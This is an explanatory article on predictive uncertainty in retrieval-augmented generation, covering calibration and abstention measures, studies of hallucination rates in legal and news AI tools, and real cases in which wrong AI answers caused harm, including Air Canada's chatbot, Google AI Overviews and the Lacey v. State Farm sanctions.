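# Predictive uncertainty in retrieval-augmented generation and the control of risk in deployed applications

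## What are retrieval-augmented generation and predictive uncertainty?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems. The system searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and passes that text to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a prompt. The model then uses the retrieved text to generate an answer. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at some date and is hard to inspect or correct, whereas operators can replace documents at any time and readers can check them. RAG usually makes wrong answers less common, but those that remain tend to look just like correct ones.

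Predictive uncertainty is the likelihood that a particular answer from the system is wrong. Operators need to estimate it to decide which answers to release, which to withhold and which to send to a person for checking. A general warning cannot guide these decisions because it applies equally to every answer. For example, Google warns users that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine, "can and will make mistakes", but this gives them no reason to check one summary more carefully than another.

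Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and basic design of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Google now uses RAG for AI Overviews, which it says more than a billion people use. The British government announced its own RAG assistant in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). More than 10,000 people had asked 26,000 questions in two earlier public pilots, according to the Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

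### One question through the system

In one of their tests, Lewis and colleagues asked their system "Who is the President of Peru?" They had already cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and run each passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same to the question when it arrives. The retriever, the component that searches the collection, multiplies the question's list by each passage's list to get a matching score, then returns the few passages with the highest scores (five or ten when Lewis and colleagues trained their system).

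In the original design the language model works from each of these passages separately, and the system combines the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the top-ranked passages. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 from the first passage and 0.2 from the second. The answer's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Doubt about which passage is relevant lowers this probability, as it should, but doubt about whether a passage is true has no effect, because the weight measures only how well the passage matches the question.

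Most systems today use a simpler method, in which the question and all the passages go into one prompt and the model generates one answer. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the confidence that models state under RAG, expresses the answer and the confidence as joint outputs of the model, computed from the question and the retrieved passages. This formula does not include the retriever's weights. Unless the builder adds them to the prompt, a passage that barely made the list is presented the same way as a perfect match.

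Working products add more stages, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a typical set. The engineers split government web pages into sections and keep the headings with the text. A router classifies each incoming message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question. The system searches by meaning, then re-ranks the results with weights that favour current and authoritative types of page. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. One filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model runs, and another checks the answer afterwards. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the user gets a partial answer. All of these stages can reduce errors, but the description includes no step that estimates the chance that an answer is wrong.

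### Correct, faithful and justifiably confident

An answer is correct if it is true, and faithful if it agrees with the retrieved documents. The confidence attached to it is justified if similar answers, produced in the same way, are correct about as often as that confidence implies. People often treat these three properties as one, and the word "hallucination" adds to the confusion because writers use it both for false statements and for statements that the sources do not support.

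The Peru question shows that an answer can be faithful to the documents and still be incorrect. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. It reported its documents fairly well, but they were out of date by 2018, so nearly all of its answers were wrong by then. Switching to the 2018 copy raised accuracy on the 2018 leaders to 68% without any retraining, which Lewis and colleagues presented as good news. However, somebody has to keep replacing the documents. Anyone who used the 2018 copy today would get, at best, a faithful answer naming Peru's president at that time. Keiko Fujimori took office on 28 July 2026, as the country's ninth president in a decade, according to ABC News' *Keiko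 Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory* (2026).

A system can also answer correctly when none of the retrieved passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% of such cases right. The model had either pieced the answer together from clues or drawn on its parametric knowledge.

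GOV.UK Chat's engineers score faithfulness, which they call "groundedness", separately from factual accuracy. However, they define factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer based on an outdated government page could pass both tests if the rest of the site had the same mistake.

Peru has had nine presidents in ten years, so a two-year-old passage about who governs it will usually be out of date. A system that assigned 95% confidence to an answer from such a passage would be overconfident even when the answer happened to be right.

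### Putting numbers on confidence

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. Some systems prompt the model to state a percentage. Calibration is how closely these scores match actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration applies only to groups of answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong.

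Suppose a system gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 60 of them are correct. Stated confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.60, and the gap is 0.30. Real systems produce many different scores, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in that bin, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Liu and colleagues use ten bins, a common choice. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. In the example, all the answers fall into a single bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

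Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The two measures can disagree completely. Here are three imaginary systems, each with 60 correct answers out of 100:

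| System | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% for the 60 correct answers, 85% for the 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| C | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |

System B has the worst calibration of the three because the answers it gives with 85% confidence are always wrong. But it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so an operator who knew where to set the confidence threshold could remove every error. System C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check.

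Real systems show milder versions of the same pattern. Liu and colleagues tested small open models with documents retrieved from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached an AUROC of 0.754, so a correct answer outscored a wrong one about three times in four, but its ECE was high, at 0.488. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a much lower ECE of 0.167, but its AUROC was 0.550, barely better than guessing. These models are far behind the best of 2026, so the figures are poor evidence about current products, but they do show that a good result on one measure does not reliably predict a good result on the other.

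A system can act on a score by abstaining, which means declining to answer or withholding an answer it has already produced. Two quantities then describe its behaviour:

coverage = answers released / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers released / answers released

If system B releases only answers above 90% confidence, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is zero. System A can only release every answer, at a selective risk of 40%, or none.

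These definitions follow Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who call selective risk "risk" in *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*. They count a withheld correct answer as harmless because an empty reply may not change what the user does. That seems too generous when someone needs to know today whether a benefit claim is due. Because withheld answers don't add to selective risk, the measure means little without coverage. A system that answered one easy question in a thousand could have a selective risk of zero. GOV.UK Chat, one indication of what a working product aims for, answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*.

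Uncertainty can also be expressed as a prediction set, a set of candidate answers built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, use such sets to compare RAG systems on multiple-choice questions. The set might contain only option B for one question and options A, B and D for another. The larger set indicates more uncertainty even if the system's top choice is right both times, so *URAG* reports set size as well as accuracy. If the chosen probability is 90%, up to one set in ten may miss the correct answer, and these can include sets with a single option. The sets are usually built by conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to fix the cut-off for including an answer. The share of sets that contain the correct answer is called coverage, which is different from the share of questions that a system answers.

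### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chen and colleagues say that confidence in a RAG answer should depend on the quality of the retrieved passages and how the model uses them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes the retriever from the generator and argues that an uncertainty score should reflect both. Some uncertainty also comes from the question itself, before retrieval begins.

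A question may be ambiguous. "Who is the president?" could refer to any country or company, and even the full Peru question doesn't specify a date. The retriever still returns a ranked list, because some passages always match better than others. GOV.UK Chat now asks clarifying questions in such cases, which removes some of the uncertainty before the search begins.

The right passage may also be missing, either because the collection does not contain it or because the retriever ranked it too low. Lewis and colleagues measured retrieval on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators had marked the Wikipedia articles that hold the evidence. The top passage came from a marked article in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. When the right passage is missing, the retriever often returns text that is on the right subject but does not settle the question, which is harder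 to notice than an empty result.

Retrieved passages can be false or contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether pregnant women can drink coffee. One retrieved document describes coffee as safe in pregnancy, another warns that too much can be risky, and the model relies mostly on the first. Outdated text often produces the same kind of conflict. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and older versions of Wikipedia articles, and an outdated passage appeared in the top five results 88% of the time. Favouring recent documents cut this to about 50%, but it also reduced the share of searches that found a current, relevant passage from 87% to 70%. When Llama 3.1 70B had one current passage and two distracting ones, 4% of its answers were wrong or misleading, and adding one outdated passage raised this to nearly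 15%.

Finally, the model may misread good material. In another test by Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt contained two dated passages, one current and one outdated, and an instruction to prefer the newer one. Qwen 2.5 7B gave wrong or misleading answers 34% of the time when the newer passage came first and 8.5% when it came last. Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, with 6% when the newer passage came first and 14% when it came last. Only the order of the passages changed, so a confidence score based solely on their quality would have missed the difference.

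A model's misreading of a passage can be subtle and hard to mark. Chen and colleagues describe a question about the purpose of revival meetings during the Second Great Awakening, a religious movement in the United States. ChatGPT answered that the meetings were meant to inspire people to seek personal salvation and to join or create small local churches. The passage it cited said that converts went on to found new churches, but not that this was the purpose of the meetings. When asked how likely its answer was to be right, the model gave a probability of 0.95. Chen and colleagues counted the answer as wrong because the reference answer was "Evangelizing", although many readers would find the two close. ECE, AUROC and selective risk all depend on how answers are marked, so strict or clumsy marking can account for some of a model's apparent overconfidence.

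For years, RAG researchers mostly measured how many answers were right. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "existing studies on RAG seldom address the issue of predictive uncertainty". They pointed out that most work on when a model should abstain had examined models answering from parametric knowledge alone. Studies of conflicts between that knowledge and the retrieved documents seldom let the system reject an answer, because they assumed that at least one of the two was true. That assumption fails when the retriever returns poor passages for a question the model cannot answer by itself. The user still gets an answer, with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong.

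## How many wrong answers remain after retrieval?

Adding documents usually reduces errors, but in recent tests of systems with retrieval, the share of faulty answers still ranged from 8% to 81%. The range is wide partly because the tests used different models and questions, and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error.

### One model with and without documents

The most direct way to measure the effect of retrieval is to give a model the same questions with and without retrieved documents. In *URAG*, Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on eight datasets. Three contain claims to check, drawn from medicine (HealthVer), science (SciFact) and conversations (DialFact). Two are about code (ODEX and LCA), and the rest cover olympiad mathematics, news summaries and general knowledge (CRAG).

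They compared eight RAG designs. Plain RAG searches once and puts ten documents into the prompt. Fusion searches with several rewordings of the question. HyDE has the model write an imaginary answer and then searches for documents that resemble it. REPLUG runs the model on each document separately and takes a weighted average of the probabilities, much like Lewis and colleagues' original design.

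Nguyen and colleagues put every question in multiple-choice form so that they could read off the model's probability for each option. In the claim-checking datasets, the options are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For open questions, such as those in CRAG, Google's Gemini wrote plausible wrong answers. Another model checked whether these were easy to confuse with the right answer, and human annotators checked the result.

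They measured uncertainty by the size of the prediction set, using about half of each dataset to find a cut-off that keeps the correct option 90% of the time and the rest for testing. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.15, the set contains the first two. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the set sizes from two versions of this procedure. Their results for the bare model and for plain RAG are:

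| Dataset | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, plain RAG | Set size, model alone | Set size, plain RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthVer | 0.45 | 0.54 | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| SciFact | 0.45 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| DialFact | 0.47 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| ODEX | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| LCA | 0.21 | 0.76 | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.34 | 0.40 | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| NewsSum | 0.36 | 0.37 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
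| CRAG | 0.55 | 0.68 | 2.61 | 2.29 |

Retrieval cut the share of wrong answers, averaged over the eight datasets, from 54% to 37%, a drop of a little under a third. More than 40% of that drop comes from LCA, which has only 82 test questions, each asking which message best describes a change to a program. On LCA, the model alone did little better than guessing, and the retrieved documents raised its accuracy and roughly halved its uncertainty.

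On HealthVer, by contrast, the average set stayed at about 2.6 of the three options, even though accuracy rose by nine points. To include the correct verdict 90% of the time, the system had to keep nearly every verdict for nearly every claim. Search was probably not the main difficulty, because 46% of the answers were wrong even though each question came with only about three medical papers to search. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plain RAG for healthcare because it was the most accurate design and slightly more cautious than the model alone. But that caution applies almost equally to every claim, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

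Across the eight designs, average accuracy and average set size had a correlation of −0.76, so more accurate designs tended to be less uncertain. I would not rely much on this correlation.

The correlation is based on eight points, and one of them, FiD, runs on a much smaller and older model that got only 31% of the questions right. Without FiD, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.33. REPLUG doesn't fit the pattern, because it was nearly as accurate as plain RAG but its sets averaged 3.4 options, compared with 2.4 for plain RAG.

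### When documents do harm

Retrieval also introduces errors on some questions that the model would have answered correctly by itself. On HealthVer, plain RAG correctly answered 27% of the questions that the model had got wrong without retrieval, and 88% of those it had got right. Per 100 questions, that is about 15 corrected answers and 5 new errors. The 27% is poor, because picking one of the three options at random would have given 33%.

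The average set size was nearly the same for both groups of questions, at 2.69 options where the model had been wrong without retrieval and 2.59 where it had been right. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that retrieval improved accuracy on the questions the model could not answer alone but did not change its uncertainty about them.

They then added ten randomly chosen irrelevant documents to the ten that the retriever had returned. On LCA, the accuracy of plain RAG fell from 0.76 to 0.22, about the same as the model's accuracy without any documents. The average set grew from 2.46 to 4.47 options, so the uncertainty rose with the errors. The DialFact result is more worrying because the irrelevant documents cancelled the whole gain in accuracy from retrieval but left some of the extra confidence. Accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.47, the same as for the model alone, while the average set held 2.36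 options, compared with 2.55 for the model alone. On ODEX, where the model already answered most questions correctly without retrieval, the irrelevant documents made almost no difference.

Retrieving more documents can have a similar effect. Fusion's accuracy on LCA fell from 0.82 with 10 documents to 0.68 with 500. Plain RAG lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on HealthVer from 0.46 to 0.41, while the model's average set shrank from 2.74 to 2.61 options.

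Misleading text elsewhere in the prompt also lowered accuracy. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues showed the model its own earlier confidence in each option, but swapped the highest value with a lower one. Plain RAG's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.40 to 0.29, even though the documents and options stayed the same.

Larger models may well cope better with poor documents, so these error rates are a bad guide to current products. The multiple-choice format also excludes some of the errors that matter most in practice, such as invented citations and false details added to true answers.

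### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its RAG-based legal research tool, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 202 questions, registered in advance so that the researchers could not select the ones the tools failed. There were 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 that asked for simple facts and 22 that contained a false premise.

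An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and answers without sources for their key claims counted as incomplete. People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. Another marker independently checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them, so small differences between tools mean little.

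Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, incomplete ones to 18% and hallucinated ones to 17%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures were about 42%, 25% and 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's practice guides, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and hallucinated on more than one in six. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents.

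The incomplete answers make the tools look safer than they were. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, as did 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Many errors came with a link to a real case. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both mistakes.

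The companies disputed the results, and Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported their first replies. LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also explained that "linked" means the user can open the source through a hyperlink, so by that definition the company kept its promise in the Wilgarten answer.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI on research it was not designed for. The company had earlier refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but it then granted access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that this tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as its LexisNexis rival. Thomson Reuters answered that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the researchers had included types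 of questions that customers rarely ask.

This objection has some merit, because a test with many difficult questions will produce more errors than everyday use. But the tools did best on the false-premise questions, and hallucination rates remained high on general legal research, including bar exam questions. Unusual questions therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Thomson Reuters' reply also included no questions or graded answers that outsiders could check.

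### Later tests of legal systems

The 2024 rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August.

The benchmarking company Vals AI ran a comparison of similar size, *VLAIR* (2025), in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

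The specialised tools' advantage was in their sources, for which they scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. Questions involving more than one jurisdiction lowered scores by an average of 14 points. Markers could give partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong.

The results may look too favorable because vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, so the comparison cannot show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have improved. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that both companies' AI tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. One lawyer's experience does not establish an error rate, but Magesh and colleagues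 had found the same kind of mistake a year earlier.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed answers from systems built by researchers to 317 questions about a French-language civil code and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The systems combined four models with two retrievers: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares meanings. Das and colleagues split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one claim.

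GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval did best, hallucinating in 20% of its answers on the GDPR and 8% on the civil code. The worst systems, both using the small Llama 3 model, reached 48% and 46%. But newer models were not always safer, since with E5 retrieval GPT-5 hallucinated in 36% of its GDPR answers, compared with 20% for the older GPT-4.

Long answers help explain why a strong model can still have a high rate of faulty answers. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were faulty. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), which is close to the observed 20%. Magesh and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for Westlaw's high rate, because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

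Das and colleagues also give a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, it is 16.6%, twice the broader rate. The stricter rate cannot be higher if the same claims were judged in the same way for both, so the strict figures are hard to interpret.

In another set of 142 questions, written by legal experts, those with false premises produced high hallucination rates. In the 2024 test, the tools had done best on such questions. The marking may explain some of the difference, because Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct on these questions if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

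*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall in newer models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

### News answers from AI assistants

The largest recent test of consumer products, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the Pew Research Center, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had a problem of some kind.

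Both figures can include answers that were entirely true but failed because they credited the wrong source or presented opinion as fact. The closest measure of factual error is the 20% of answers in which the EBU found major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information.

Sourcing problems were more common and varied greatly between products. ASIS International reports significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, against less than 25% for each of the other assistants. This largely explains why Gemini had significant issues of any type in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of its competitors.

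The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. The EBU compared only the BBC's results from the two rounds and found that the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since assistants compete with them for audiences and may misquote their reporting. But journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents a story their own newsroom published.

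### The same answer under different rules

Suppose a legal tool states a rule correctly but cites an unrelated case. Magesh and colleagues would call this a hallucination. Vals AI's markers could give it full marks for accuracy and take points off for its sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and before the relevant court. By that standard, even a real case that once supported the claim could fail.

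If the tool adds a true detail that the evidence does not contain, Das and colleagues would count the whole answer as hallucinated, even if its other 17 claims were sound. Vals AI let its markers accept answers that were more complete than the reference.

Studies also treat refusals differently. Nguyen and colleagues gave their systems no way to refuse, and Vals AI's main accuracy figures cover the questions a product could answer. Magesh and colleagues divided hallucinations by all questions, including those a tool declined. By that measure, a tool that hallucinates on 30 of 100 questions could cut its rate to about 15% by refusing half of the questions at random, even though its remaining answers would be no more reliable.

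## What have wrong answers cost in real use?

Wrong answers from AI systems have cost an airline C$812 and two law firms $31,100. One of the firms' clients also lost her chance to see documents she wanted for her lawsuit. In other cases, one search summary wrongly linked a publisher to another company's scams, and another gave people with cancer bad dietary advice. The harm in these cases is much harder to measure. Some of these systems are known to use retrieval, but it is unclear from the public record whether others do.

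Cases like these cannot show how often errors occur. An error reaches a court or a newspaper only if somebody notices it, can prove it and thinks it is worth pursuing. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 cases of AI hallucinations in US federal courts in the first quarter of 2026. To turn that count into a rate, we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many false citations nobody caught. Many court orders don't name the tool used, according to a list of sanctions kept by the legal software company Vaquill AI, so the cases also cannot show whether retrieval helps.

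### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel.

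Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee said each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt then paid full fare both ways, C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

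In February 2024, the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 and the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It took Moffatt 15 months to get the order, and many customers would have given up sooner.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it was a RAG system. It may have displayed replies that an employee had written in advance, in which case the error was in the text itself and a confidence score would not have helped. If a language model generated the reply, automatically comparing it with the linked page could have revealed the contradiction before Moffatt saw it.

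### A publisher and another company's scam

Google's AI Overviews use retrieval. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and claimed that it lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name. Further down, it listed the typical features of the scam and offered advice on what to do.

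The publisher and a subsidiary took Google to Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026). The court found that none of the linked pages connected them with the dubious business named in the overview. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about that business, did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

The harm was to the companies' reputation, and the judgment does not identify any customer they lost. Their lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the search still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

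On 28 May the court issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the two companies' legal fees. The companies must pay the rest and 20% of Google's legal fees, because the court rejected part of their request. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June, when Connor (2026) reported it in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Google told Reuters that the case concerned narrow, specific errors and not the basic operation of AI Overviews, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

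A confidence estimate could plausibly have prevented this harm, but only if it scored each claim separately. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained of paying for subscriptions they had not received. So some of the overview's claims had some support online, but the cited pages did not support the claimed link to the other business. A single score for the whole answer could have hidden that difference.

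The court noted that Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their authors. This test of faithfulness would have caught the invented connection, but would have missed the same falsehood if one of those pages had contained it.

### Health advice in search summaries

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that an AI Overview had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called this "really dangerous". Android Authority reported that other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with an abnormal result could conclude that it was fine.

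Any harm from wrong health answers falls on patients and their doctors. It is hard to trace, because a person who changes their diet after a search seldom leaves a record linking the change to the search. Health errors are therefore less likely than false legal citations to appear in a list of cases, even though they may do more damage.

Google removed its AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Removing answers for particular phrases is a weak remedy, because patients can word the same question in many ways.

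In its defence, Google says that AI Overviews appear only when it has high confidence in their quality, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. It also said that its clinicians review health content and that not all of The Guardian's examples were inaccurate. If Google applies such a filter, the faulty answers passed it. Outsiders cannot judge the filter without knowing what its score measures and how often answers above the threshold are wrong.

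Each number in the liver ranges may have been right for some group of patients, so even a well-calibrated system could have given the answer a high score. But the answer left out which patients the numbers applied to. The system could have given separate ranges for different groups or asked for the reader's age and sex.

The way Google presented the advice may have made matters worse. Gregory later reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

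### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm and wanted access to internal documents that the company said were legally privileged. In April 2025 her lawyers filed a ten-page brief on the question. A sanctions order in the Central District of California (2025) found that about nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited authorities did not exist, and several quotations from judges were fake.

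The errors came from an outline that a lawyer at Ellis George had prepared with AI and sent to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them how he had made it. In a sworn statement quoted by the ABA Journal, he said he had relied in part on AI features in CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. Thomson Reuters makes the first two and has promoted RAG as a safeguard against hallucination in its Westlaw tool. But the order does not establish which product generated which citation, so the case does not prove that a retrieval-based tool invented any of them.

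The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief checked the cases he had found himself. He did not check the cases in the outline, because he trusted the other firm and assumed that somebody there had checked them. K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools until they completed training, but this did not address AI-generated text from outside the firm.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute over documents, found the brief interesting enough to look up the authorities it cited. He told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of them. They filed a new version the same day without those two, but about half a dozen other AI errors remained. Wilner later wrote that he had nearly included the false material in a judicial order.

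Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. State Farm's lawyers had put those costs at nearly $25,000, so the defence bore most of the expense, although it would have needed to write its own brief anyway. Wilner recognised that Lacey was "clearly not at fault" and she owed none of the money, but he struck out her briefs and refused her request for access to documents.

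Confidence scores next to the citations might have prompted the first lawyer to check the doubtful ones. But they would have helped the second firm only if he had left them in the outline, and he had not even mentioned that he had used AI.

A simpler check, searching a legal database, would also have caught the worst errors. The search shows whether a case exists and whether it contains the quoted words, and Wilner found the problem this way. Deciding whether a real case supports a lawyer's argument takes more work. Lacey's lawyers said that some of the fake quotations in her brief expressed the law correctly, which would have made them harder to spot by reading alone.

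### Legal research products in 2026

In *United States v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit began to suspect AI use when it saw a lawyer's file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*, quotes the court's April 2026 opinion, which identified "three problematic citations". According to Vaquill AI, the court denied fees to the lawyer, whom it had appointed, and referred him for possible discipline.

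The file name links the brief to CoCounsel more directly than any evidence in Lacey's case linked a filing to a particular product. It does not show whether CoCounsel searched for cases before generating the text, or whether the lawyer changed the citations afterwards.

In January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia punished two lawyers over a motion containing eight fake citations. The citations came from a tool described as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). One lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit provider of legal services. The other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a "lesson" to others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

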